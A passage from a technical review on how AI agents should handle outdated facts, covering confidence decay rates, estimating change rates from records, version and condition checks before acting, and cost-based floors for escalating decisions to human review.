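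Developers had found 12 of the 14 during incidents or while restructuring code. The audit doesn't separate the two, so it is unclear how many of the 12 had caused a failure. Gilda and Gilda add that expiry alerts would have flagged all 14 in advance, but such alerts flag all evidence whose window has ended, including any that is still good.

The team would have learned more by repeating the load tests and benchmarks behind all 62 decisions. It could then have counted the changed results to see how many decisions had lost their support, and used the rate of change to set future expiry dates.

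### Retrieval priority mistaken for probability

An assistant that remembers thousands of facts about its user can give the model only a few of them at a time. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts such facts into ten categories and an "other" group, each with its own half-life. Facts about identity and relationships have a half-life of 19 days, financial facts 5 days, and logistics, such as the time of a flight, 4 days.

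An identity fact, such as a person's name or employer, has 34% of its original weight after one month and 0.2% after six months. If the weight were the probability that the fact is still true, 0.2% would mean that almost everybody changes their name and employer within six months.

The weight makes sense as a retrieval priority. The system combines it with the similarity between the fact and the user's question:

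α × weight + (1 − α) × similarity

For identity facts α is 0.10, so similarity matters far more than age, and an old fact can still rank first if it fits the question. For financial facts α is only 0.05, and Mullick and Tüzün explain that such facts "rarely become less true". The half-life of 5 days would contradict this if it measured how long the facts stay true.

Mullick and Tüzün set their decay rates to improve ranking rather than to estimate the chance that a fact still holds. In an earlier version, identity facts kept 65% of their weight after six months, which is a more believable estimate of that chance than the later rate. But the ranking was worse, because identity facts took 64% of the places in the top five results whatever the question was. The share fell to about 30% when Mullick and Tüzün brought the rates of the different categories much closer together.

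A good ranking is also weak evidence that a decay rate is correct. Mullick and Tüzün found that, for ten of the eleven categories, multiplying or dividing the decay rate by four barely changed which ten facts were retrieved. For an identity fact that is thirty days old, this range of rates gives weights from 0.01 to 0.76. A purchasing agent that used the weight as a probability would hold an order at 0.01 and might send it at 0.76.

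Priority can even rise while the probability stays the same. If the user has a dentist's appointment in three weeks, the system gives it more weight as the date approaches and removes it afterwards. The appointment is no more likely to be real the day before, but it is more useful to mention then.

*Zengram-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) separates confidence from importance in a memory system that runs inside a web browser. A fact's confidence rises when the agent confirms the fact and falls when something contradicts it, while its importance decays with a half-life. An unused fact can therefore become unimportant without seeming false. But time alone never lowers confidence, so a price that nobody has checked for a year keeps its score of 0.99. The factory needs a confidence score that falls at the rate the terms change, and a separate priority score if its agent has too many facts to read at once.

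### Learning a change rate from records

The factory can estimate the change rate by counting how often terms lapse. Suppose the rate r is constant. The probability that terms last for t days is exp(−rt), and the probability density for lapsing at exactly t days is r × exp(−rt). If n sets of terms lapsed during a total of T days of watching, multiplying these factors together gives

rⁿ × exp(−rT)

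which is largest when r = n/T. The best estimate is the number of changes divided by the total time watched.

For example, the factory checks ten sets of terms every day, starting on different dates. Four lapse, after 10, 30, 50 and 70 days, and the other six have each gone unchanged for 40 days so far. The ten sets have held for a total of 160 + 240 = 400 days, so the estimated rate is 4/400, or 0.01 a day.

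The six unchanged sets must stay in the calculation. Statisticians call them censored because the factory knows only that they lasted at least 40 days. Leaving them out gives an estimate of 4/160, or 0.025 a day, and treating them as having lapsed on the last day gives 10/400, which is also 0.025. Either mistake would lower the confidence in a thirty-day-old claim to 0.47 instead of 0.73.

Four lapses are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.003 to 0.026 a day, which gives a score after thirty days of between 0.91 and 0.46. If there had been no lapses in the 400 days, the estimated rate would be zero and the score would never fall. A cautious upper limit in that case is 3/400, or 0.0075 a day, because any higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a lapse.

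The timing of the checks also affects the estimated rate. Suppose the factory looks at 100 sets of terms only once, after thirty days, and finds that 26 have lapsed. Dividing 26 by 3,000 days gives 0.0087 a day, which is slightly too low because it counts the full thirty days even for terms that lapsed sooner. A better estimate uses the share that survived, 74%, and is −ln(0.74)/30, or 0.010 a day.

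Karhade applies the same approach to facts in general, using the curve that lets the rate vary with a fact's age. A new value that differs meaningfully from the old one counts as a change, and a repeat of the old value counts as confirmation that the fact lasted at least until then. The factory should count each day of survival only once, but Karhade's formula, as written, adds the full time since the first recording at every confirmation. A fact confirmed after 10, 20 and 30 days therefore contributes 60 days of survival instead of 30.

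Pooling all the records can hide large differences between suppliers. If one supplier changes its terms every week and another once a year, a year of watching both gives 53 changes in 730 supplier-days, or 0.073 a day. That is about half the true rate for the first supplier and more than 25 times the true rate for the second. But a separate rate can't be estimated for a new supplier, because it has no records yet.

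Karhade's solution is to estimate rates at three levels: the kind of fact, the setting, and the individual person or thing. A new individual starts with the rate for its setting and moves towards its own rate as its records accumulate. The factory could likewise start a new supplier at the average rate for similar suppliers.

In this method, Karhade doesn't let the estimated life of a fact fall below the typical time between observations, reasoning that a value can't be stale before a new one could have arrived. This confuses how often a fact changes with how often somebody checks it. If the factory read a supplier's page once a month, no price on it could have an estimated life of less than a month, even if the supplier changed its prices daily.

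### A clinical example

Karhade illustrates the method with the records of a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer. On day 210, a doctor asks about the patient's current status. Each fact has a shelf life, the time after which about 37% of such facts still hold. The table shows the weight each fact gets based on its age, first using its own shelf life and then using a shelf life of 90 days for every fact.

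| Fact | Age in days | Own shelf life in days | Weight | Weight with 90 days for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current treatment | 10 | 98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gene mutation | 160 | 3,847 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Previous treatment | 130 | 98 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Three blood pressure readings | 102 to 110 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The system multiplies these weights by how closely each fact matches the question. The current treatment ranks first and the mutation second when facts have separate shelf lives, but if every fact has a 90-day shelf life, the mutation ranks last, below blood pressure readings more than three months old.

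The separate shelf lives give a better ranking, but the weights are still not the probabilities a doctor would need. The previous treatment has a weight of 0.27, even though the record shows that another treatment replaced it on day 200, so the chance that it is still current is close to zero. Decay is useful when nobody has seen a newer value, but the software shouldn't rely on it once one is in the record.

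The shelf lives are estimates from artificial data. Karhade set the true values in advance, so the estimates can be checked against them.

| Kind of fact | Shelf life set in advance, in days | Estimated shelf life, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing measurements, such as blood pressure | 20 | 4.3 |
| Current state, such as treatment | 245 | 98 |
| Permanent facts, such as a mutation | 2,981 | 3,847 |

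The method put the three kinds in the right order, which is enough for many rankings, but its estimates were far off. For a fast-changing measurement that is ten days old, the original curve gives a probability of 0.61 and the estimated curve gives 0.14. Pooling may explain part of the error, because the artificial data included different settings and more than half of the records for these measurements came from intensive care, where values change fastest.

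Karhade also tested retrieval with 200 questions on the same artificial data. With one learned rate for each kind of fact, 26.6% of the top ten results were current, compared with 24.8% when the system ignored age. But the first current result tended to appear further down the list. The mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the first result were always current, fell from 0.457 to 0.233.

### Whether decay makes confidence more accurate

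One could test decay directly by taking claims with recorded confidence scores, checking at various ages whether each claim still held, and comparing the Brier scores with and without decay. The table shows the average scores such a test should give for the factory's terms if the true change rate is 0.01 a day. Lower scores are better.

| Days since the reading | No decay | Half-life of 30 days | Expiry after 60 days, then 0.1 | Change rate of 0.01 a day |
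|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| 30 | 0.261 | 0.252 | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| 90 | 0.586 | 0.318 | 0.332 | 0.240 |

For week-old evidence, the 30-day half-life is slightly worse than no decay. For 90-day-old evidence it is much better, although its score of 0.12 is still far below the true probability of 0.40. A test of mostly old facts would therefore make almost any decay rule look good.

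None of the results reported for these agent systems makes this comparison on real facts. Xu comes closest, with an artificial set of company policies that exist in several versions. SmartVector had an ECE of 0.244 and 13.3% of its answers were outdated, compared with 0.470 and 35.0% for a search by text similarity alone. But SmartVector also records when each policy is valid and which version replaced which, so the improvement may have little to do with decay. An ECE of 0.244 also means that confidence and accuracy still differed by about 24 percentage points on average.

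Mullick and Tüzün tested whether an assistant retrieved the right facts and gave the right answers, using 516 questions about 40 invented people whose circumstances changed over 18 simulated months. In one version of their system, removing the separate decay rates lowered the share of questions passed from 73% to 66% and raised the rate of outdated results from 8% to 16%. This is good evidence that decay can improve retrieval.

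A second experiment removed the categories, their decay rates and several other features. The system kept only the rules that replace old values, drop past events and hide statements that the user had withdrawn. The number of correct answers hardly changed, but the share of questions with a made-up or unsupported answer rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. Mullick and Tüzün describe the benefit of the categories as better calibration, but they didn't compare any score with how often the answers were correct. On BEAM, a benchmark that other researchers built, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, and a version with all these rules switched off answered 135 correctly.

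The best evidence for decaying probabilities comes from two studies outside agent memory, Cho and Garcia-Molina's daily downloads of web pages and the simulated robot tests of Nguyen Canh and colleagues. In both, the rates came from repeated observations of the things in question, and the factory would need the same kind of record for its suppliers' terms.

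## Checking whether the facts have changed before acting

A decay formula estimates the chance that a fact still holds when nobody has checked it again. Often the software can recheck the fact just before acting, which replaces the estimate with a new observation, although the fact can still change between the recheck and the action.

### The gap between looking and acting

An agent that operates a web browser usually captures the page, works out what to do and then clicks. The page can change while the model is working. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent was about to click. A person would see the advertisement appear and wait, but the agent's click opens it.

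*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of this gap that average 6.5 seconds for desktop tasks and range from about 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. Such a gap is harmless for the supplier's terms in the purchasing example. At a change rate of 0.01 a day, the chance that the terms lapse within 6.5 seconds is less than one in a million. Seconds matter for facts that change quickly, such as whether the last unit of a popular part is still in stock, and for pages that are still loading, because a page is much more likely to change just after it opens than its average rate suggests.

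The gap is much longer when an action has to wait. The factory's order waits days for the rest of its batch, and other actions wait for approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026), a paper on automatic reviewers that approve an agent's actions, measures an approval's age from the time of the observation, not the time of the verdict. If the agent reads the supplier's page on Friday, a manager approves the order on Tuesday, and the software sends it on Wednesday, the evidence is five days old, not one.

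Many tasks leave room for such errors. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information from an earlier call still being current. A change between the calls could therefore do harm, but this count doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

One remedy is to shorten the gap between the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tool calls into single tools, so the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. This cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, but it only works where ordinary code can decide whether to go ahead. Their automatic detector, which used descriptions of the tools, found at most 25% of the risky sequences. All their measures together lowered the share of executed runs with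 a risky gap from 12% to 8%.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest safeguard is an age limit, which needs only a timestamp. With a seven-day limit, the factory would act on a seven-day-old reading and refuse an eight-day-old one, although the share of terms that still hold falls only from about 93% to 92% between those two days.

A version check is more precise. Many databases give each record a number that goes up with every change. The software notes the number when the agent reads the record and compares it with the current number before acting. The record passes only if the two numbers match, however old it is. But a new version number doesn't show whether the change matters.

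A condition check tests the facts that an action depends on. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an 80-pound refund when its limit is 100 pounds, then waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to 90 pounds, but not if the limit falls to 50 pounds or a colleague pays the refund first. All four changes produce a new version number, so a version check would stop the refund in every case.

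If software checks a condition and then writes, the facts can change in between. The most precise safeguard is to do both together. For example, a database can check that nobody has recorded a refund yet and record one in a single operation. Web servers can offer something similar by accepting a request only if its version tag still matches the current version.

The factory can't build a joined check alone, because the supplier's system has to enforce it. If that system accepts a maximum price and a latest delivery date with each order, and rejects any order it can't fill within those limits, the agent can't buy on lapsed terms, however old its reading is.

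### An audit note and a failed validation

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare these checks on matched pairs of harmless and harmful changes. In one example, an agent has read that a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, has passed validation. The agent is about to promote it, making it the copy others use. The snapshot is at version 17.

| Change before the promotion | New version | Safe to promote? | Check for any change in the system | Version check | Condition check |
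|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | No | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Someone adds an audit note | 18 | Yes | Stops | Stops | Allows |
| Someone adds a note to a separate log | 17 | Yes | Stops | Allows | Allows |

The audit note and the failed validation affect the version number in the same way, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The condition check distinguishes them because it reads the validation result.

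Zheng and colleagues built 16 such operations on a real database, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. They tested each guard on 3,520 decisions, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes and a few cases with no change. A second program made its changes at the worst moment, in any gap between the check and the write. The last column of the next table covers five other hazards that the written conditions did not mention.

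| Guard | Harmless changes stopped | Harmful changes missed | Unforeseen hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | Not reported |
| Condition check, then a separate write | 0% | 100% | Not reported |
| Any change in the system, joined to the write | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Version check, joined to the write | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Condition check, joined to the write | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

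The separate check looks useless here only because every change fell between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check led to unsafe writes, compared with 66% of attempts without any check in one of the busiest settings. A separate check therefore removes most of the risk. Joining the check to the write matters most when an action is hard to undo or when an agent acts so often that rare errors add up.

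A version check wrongly stops more attempts when more of the changes are harmless. In the busy setting, it wrongly stopped 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. When most changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition check and 33.5% with the version check.

The five unforeseen hazards show that a condition check tests only what a developer thought to write down. In one case, an approval had expired since the agent read it, and no condition covered expiry. The version check caught the expiry because the record had changed. A developer could use both checks. An order would go through if its version is unchanged, and an expensive order would get a closer look if its version has changed but every written condition still holds.

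Neither check caught a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete, because the reference was in another table. Zheng and colleagues added a test for references, which worked if another program had already saved the reference. If that program was still saving it, the agent deleted the file in all 100 trials. The errors stopped only when a shared lock made the agent and the other program take turns. Lyu and colleagues found the same problem with a spending policy held outside the order record. After the policy had changed, a joined check on the order alone allowed all 100 actions, while one that also covered the policy's version rejected all 100.

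The software, not the model, should keep the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software used its own record. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then moved the record to version 18, the check passed.

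The models' stated confidence could not replace a check, because it predicted whether a write would be safe only about as well as chance (AUROC between 0.40 and 0.57). Larger models did no better than small ones. This is to be expected, since the models could not see the changes.

A stopped agent may also try again. In a further test where no retry was safe, four small models retried after 48.2% of stops when the software reported only that the version had changed and showed a possibly outdated copy of the record. Showing the current record lowered this to 26.6%. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%.

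### Checks on a changing screen

Web pages rarely provide a version number for the facts an agent needs, so the software has to monitor the page itself. Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents on 14 tasks in which the page changed before the agent acted. In one, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was working. All ten agents failed the tasks with changing prices or stock. Three agents that selected page elements by identity instead of screen position handled moving buttons and pop-ups, but identifying the right button doesn't detect a change in the price next to it.

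Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one agent. The monitor recorded changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model was working, and cancelled the action if there were any. Over ten runs of each task, the agent failed in all 14 tasks without the monitor and in none with it. A warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click.

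All these tasks contained a change that mattered, so the test couldn't measure false stops. False stops would probably be common on ordinary websites, where advertisements refresh all the time. Cancelling an action also leaves the task unfinished.

Su and colleagues try to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Their system, NightWatch, uses a small second model to monitor the screen by answering fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the intended button is still there. Simple rules then interrupt the main model, discard its planned click or notify it that the page has finished loading. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 desktop tasks, success stayed about the same, but the agent spent a third less time on everything other than reasoning, mainly because it no longer waited a fixed time after each action.

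### Whether models notice outdated information

Checks would matter less if models recognised outdated information by themselves. On the STALE benchmark from Chao and colleagues, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%, and results depended heavily on how the question was put. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant may be asked whether the user still cycles to work, asked for a bike maintenance plan that assumes daily rides, or asked to suggest a commute for the week. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

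| What the question requires | New information about the same fact | New information about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Reject a request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Use the new situation without a reminder | 71% | 55% |

Models are worst at handling requests like a buyer's instruction to "order ten more at the agreed price." Software could first ask the model separately whether the agreed price still holds. Models answer that question much better, though still not reliably when the change was to something else, such as the supplier's ownership.

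A memory system can retrieve new information and still answer incorrectly. Chao and colleagues found that one such system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of the cases where a request assumed the old fact. Even then, 99% of its answers were wrong. Their own prototype decides which old memories to mark as outdated when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype rejected about three quarters of the requests with outdated assumptions, but used the new situation without a reminder in fewer than half the cases.

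An agent that receives only old information may have no sign that the facts have changed. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write code that called functions from Python projects. The arguments of all 17 functions had changed, and the prompts did not indicate whether a code snippet was old or current.

| Snippet supplied | Calls in the old form, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Calls in the old form, GPT-4.1 mini |
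|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Both, in either order | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

With no snippet, each model wrote the correct call only once, and its other attempts matched neither the old nor the current form. The old snippet therefore replaced obvious failures with plausible code for an outdated version of the function. Both models are small or fairly old, and with 17 cases the true rate behind "15 of 17" could be anywhere from about 66% to 97%. Still, adding the current version to the snippets prevented most of the errors, which is a good reason to make sure it is included.

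Agents that can check their memories may check the wrong ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six memories and let them look up the source records of two before making a business decision. One memory prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. In three experiments with six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models followed the outdated prohibition about 75% of the time.

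The models could use the newer record when they saw it. They seldom chose to look up that memory, but in the first experiment all 32 decisions were right when they did. Forcing them to use one of their two lookups on it raised the number of right decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory didn't help, probably because a date shows that something has changed but not whether the change affects the decision.

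A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action raised the number of right decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. But the outdated memory in this test was itself a limit on the action that looked most attractive, so the instruction might do much less if the outdated memory were an ordinary price. Wang and colleagues propose a more general rule of checking memories where an error would materially change the loss from the action. For the factory, that means checking the price and part number on an order, but not the supplier's slogan.

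### Recording what each conclusion depends on

When a fact changes, conclusions based on it may no longer hold. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's price and concludes that this supplier is the cheapest, that buying 50 parts instead of 20 is worthwhile, and that the order fits the month's budget. If the price changes, the agent needs to recheck all three conclusions, but not its conclusion that the part fits the pump.

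A dependency record makes this possible by storing each conclusion with links to the facts behind it. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the method to agents' memories, traces it to the truth maintenance systems that Doyle described in 1979. Such a system stores a justification for every belief. When a premise no longer holds, the system follows the links and withdraws the beliefs that have lost their support, but a belief with a second, independent justification can stay.

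The links also let the agent measure a conclusion's age from the facts it was based on. If the agent concluded yesterday that a supplier was cheapest, using a price it read thirty days ago, the conclusion looks one day old. Calculating decay from yesterday would give the price a score of 0.98 instead of 0.73.

An agent can have the newest facts and still follow an old plan. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe a planner that stores a plan to ship an order before the customer cancels it. A second agent retrieves both the latest plan and the cancellation, but still ships the order because the plan was based on the earlier requirement. In 30 live runs with such a change, a system that checked only whether the agent's facts were current followed the old plan every time. A system that compared the plan's recorded inputs with the current ones completed all 30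 tasks correctly.

Marking a conclusion for recheck is better than deleting it, because the conclusion may still be correct after the change. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel itinerary, but a new destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. *MemShift* (2026) points out that build systems, which recompile the parts of a program that depend on a changed file, always get the same result from the same inputs. A language model may not, so deleting and recreating a conclusion can introduce a new error.

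The method's reliability depends on its links. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents by Lyu and colleagues, a model extracts the justifications from dialogue but sees only part of the memory, so it can miss some. To measure the effect of missing links, they deleted the only link to a critical fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases. Their system then allowed unsafe actions in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of cases, so nearly every missing link led to an error.

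It is safer for the software to log everything it gave the model when the model reached the conclusion. Some of these inputs will be irrelevant and cause unnecessary rechecks, but the software won't depend on the model's account of its own reasons. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) says the record should also include failed checks, so that they are available for a later revision.

### When a change signal can replace the clock

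If the software can compare versions or test conditions when it acts, it should use the result instead of an estimate based on age. For example, if the supplier's page has a reliable version number that hasn't changed after thirty days, the factory's score should return from 0.73 to its starting value of 0.99. That value is below 1 because the software may have misread the page. Comparing the order with the current terms can catch both a change and a misreading.

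The software can get this information by asking just before it acts or by receiving an announcement of every change. Chen and colleagues compare the costs. Let ρ be the number of changes per action, N the number of agents, a the cost of one announcement to one agent, and q the cost of asking about everything that one action needs. Asking is cheaper when

ρ × (N − 1) × a > q

In tests with five agents, asking whether facts had changed delayed each action by between 143 and 237 milliseconds, even as the rate of changes rose 64-fold. The delay from announcing changes rose from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds. Announcements would suit a factory that orders daily from a supplier whose terms last 100 days on average, but asking just before it orders would work better for a stock count that changes every few minutes.

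Some facts have no version number to check, such as a price quoted over the phone, a count of parts on a shelf, or a buyer's wish to have the part. For these, the software has to use confidence decay, with a rate taken from past records. It also needs decay when a recheck costs money, because the chance that the fact has changed helps determine whether the recheck is worth the price. It has to rely on decay alone if a recheck fails because the supplier's website is down.

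## Setting the confidence floor

A developer can set a better confidence floor by comparing the harm an error would do with what it would take to avoid one than by picking a round number such as 0.9.

### A floor from two costs

Suppose an order is right with probability p and a wrong order costs L. If the software sends the order, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a person who never makes mistakes reviews it first, the cost is R, the price of the review. Sending is no more expensive than review when (1 − p)L ≤ R, which means

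p ≥ 1 − R/L

In the purchasing example, L is 500 euros and R is 25, so the floor is 0.95. The floor depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a factory where an error costs 50,000 euros and a review costs 2,500 would have the same floor.

Chow described the general rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply it to language-model agents in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) and prove that no other floor has a lower expected loss if the scores are calibrated.

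The rule needs less information than it may seem to. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it is enough to know which side of the threshold a probability is on. A fresh order goes out whether its score is 0.97 or 0.99. For an order that has to wait, however, the exact score matters, because a score that starts at p(0) and decays at rate r reaches a floor f after

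t = ln(p(0)/f)/r

At a change rate of 0.01 a day, a score of 0.99 takes 4.1 days to fall to 0.95, and a score of 0.97 takes 2.1 days.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a share e of orders still turns out wrong after review, escalation costs R + eL, and the floor becomes

1 − e − R/L

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost of the same form, a weighted expert error plus a fixed charge. With an e of 0.02, the factory's floor is 0.93, and the score falls to it after 6.3 days. The floor is lower because a fallible reviewer prevents fewer losses for the same 25 euros. R also includes any other cost of escalation. If holding an order for review delays a repair and costs another 10 euros on average, the floor falls to 0.91.

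These crossing times are less certain than the floors. The 95% interval for the factory's change rate is about 0.003 to 0.026 a day, so the score could fall to 0.95 after anywhere from 2 to 14 days.

### Sending, rechecking or escalating

A third option is for the factory to recheck the supplier's terms for 2 euros. The recheck detects any change since the agent read them but not a misreading, so if nothing has changed, the score returns to 0.99 rather than 1.

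On day eight, the probability that the terms still stand is 0.923, and the probability that the order is right is 0.99 × 0.923, or 0.914. Sending the order without review has an expected cost of 0.086 × 500, or 43 euros, while review by a perfect reviewer costs 25 euros.

The cost of a recheck depends on what happens next. Assume that the order goes to the reviewer if the terms have lapsed and goes out if they haven't. The expected cost is then

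2 + 0.077 × 25 + 0.923 × 0.01 × 500 = 8.5 euros

More than half of this comes from the last term, the risk that the agent misread the page in the first place.

Rechecking becomes cheaper than sending after about ten hours, when the score has fallen only to 0.986. It stays cheaper than going straight to review until day 230, when there is a 90% chance that the terms have lapsed. As a score ages, the agent should therefore look for new evidence before passing the order to a person. On day eight, only about 8% of rechecked orders would need a person.

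A person is the better choice when the recheck is unavailable, too expensive or inconclusive. If the supplier's website is down, the software can only place the order or send it to review, and it should send it to review once the score is below 0.95. If a recheck cost more than about 19 euros, it would not be the cheapest option at any age. A person should also decide when sources conflict, for example when the page is unchanged but the supplier has emailed to announce a price rise.

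The best choice also depends on the cost of an error. The next table changes only that cost and keeps the order at eight days old.

| Cost of a wrong order | Send now | Recheck, and send if unchanged | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 3.4 | 4.3 | 25 | Send |
| 500 euros | 43 | 8.5 | 25 | Recheck |
| 5,000 euros | 431 | 50 | 25 | Review |

The score is 0.914 in every row. Sending is cheapest when an error costs less than about 51 euros, and review is cheapest above about 2,300 euros. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the alternative to acting is abandoning the action. As the cost of an error rises, the best first move for the same stored fact can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

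A check is worth paying for only if it can change the decision, so it makes sense to skip this 2-euro check even with 5,000 euros at stake. The floor for that order is 0.995, and even a clean recheck brings the score back only to 0.99, so the order would go to a person whatever the recheck found.

Wang and colleagues built this principle into a gate that chooses checks by their expected value. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, the gate spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved a harmful action, but both held back more than half of the proposed actions. The gate let 44% proceed, and the fixed policy let 39% proceed.

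An agent can also get new evidence in ways other than rechecking the source. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that an agent should ask whether its evidence is ready for the decision. It distinguishes between acquiring missing evidence, transforming existing evidence, and probing a system to see how it responds. The factory's agent could turn a table of discounts into one price for 20 units, or put the part in the supplier's online basket to see what it would be charged. Either might reveal a misreading, which the 2-euro recheck can't do.

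### If the 0.99 was wrong from the start

All of these figures depend on the agent's original 0.99 being calibrated. In Sánchez's audit, the answers that GPT-5.6-sol scored at 90 or above had an average score of about 98, but only about 82% of them were right.

If the purchasing agent is also right only 82% of the time when it states 0.99, sending the order has an expected cost of 90 euros on the first day, compared with 25 for a review. The order starts below both floors, so it should never have been automatic. A recheck would not help, because it would confirm that the terms had not changed and leave the true confidence at 0.82. At the example's change rate, a true 0.99 takes 19 days to fall to 0.82.

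DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if scores are too high by a constant amount, the effective floor falls by the same amount. Here the excess is 0.17, so software that compares the stated score with 0.95 would send orders with a true probability as low as 0.78.

They also tested whether models escalate sensibly by themselves. Eight models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose between acting on the prediction and escalating. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case. The researchers used the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and above 100% for two other models. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this estimate.

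When the prompt added that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the correct floor was 0.75. With this information and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time. A small Qwen model, trained on worked calculations, reached 100%. But the prompt also supplied the accuracy, which made the calculation easy. Without it, the trained model made up a figure and was right only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio. Estimating the probability is the hard part, because one line of code can compare a good estimate with the floor.

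If a developer can't correct the scores, setting separate floors for different kinds of case can sometimes compensate for the errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. The factory could do something similar by accepting a stated confidence of 0.99 for plain supplier pages and sending every complicated one to a person.

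### Choosing a cutoff from recorded cases

Costs are often hard to estimate. Selective prediction avoids estimating them by setting a limit on the error rate or the amount of review, then looking for a cutoff that meets it. A higher cutoff usually lowers the error rate among automated cases but also reduces their number.

Chow's work also describes this trade-off. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold, so each additional review prevents fewer errors. At the factory's floor of 0.95, the next 100 orders sent for review each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Reviewing them costs 2,500 euros and prevents five errors, which would also have cost 2,500 euros. Reviewing orders with scores above 0.95 costs more than it saves.

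Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* reports a test of selective prediction on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Snowflake, a software vendor, ran the test on its own product. The model assigned each complaint to one of seven categories and gave a confidence score. Snowflake used 300 complaints to choose a cutoff that would automate as many as possible with an error rate of at most 5%. It then applied that cutoff, 0.906, unchanged to 3,000 later complaints and compared it with a cutoff of 0.8.

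| Cutoff | Automated | Errors among them | Error rate | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 362 | 12.1% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2,340 | 158 | 6.8% | 660 |
| 0.906 | 1,524 | 55 | 3.6% | 1,476 |

The chosen cutoff met its target, with an upper limit of 4.5% on the error rate at 95% confidence. This was a fair test because the mix of complaints had changed, with credit reporting making up 33% of an early sample and 61% of the test. The 300 complaints alone could not have shown that the cutoff met its target, because it had let through 6 errors in 131 automated cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

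The table also shows diminishing returns from raising the cutoff. If reviewers made no mistakes, the first 660 reviews would catch 204 errors, but the next 816 would catch only 103. Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.906 is therefore worthwhile only if a misrouted complaint costs more than about eight reviews. Snowflake didn't estimate either cost, so the test can't show which cutoff is better for a bank. Snowflake also counted the bureau's recorded categories as correct without checking them.

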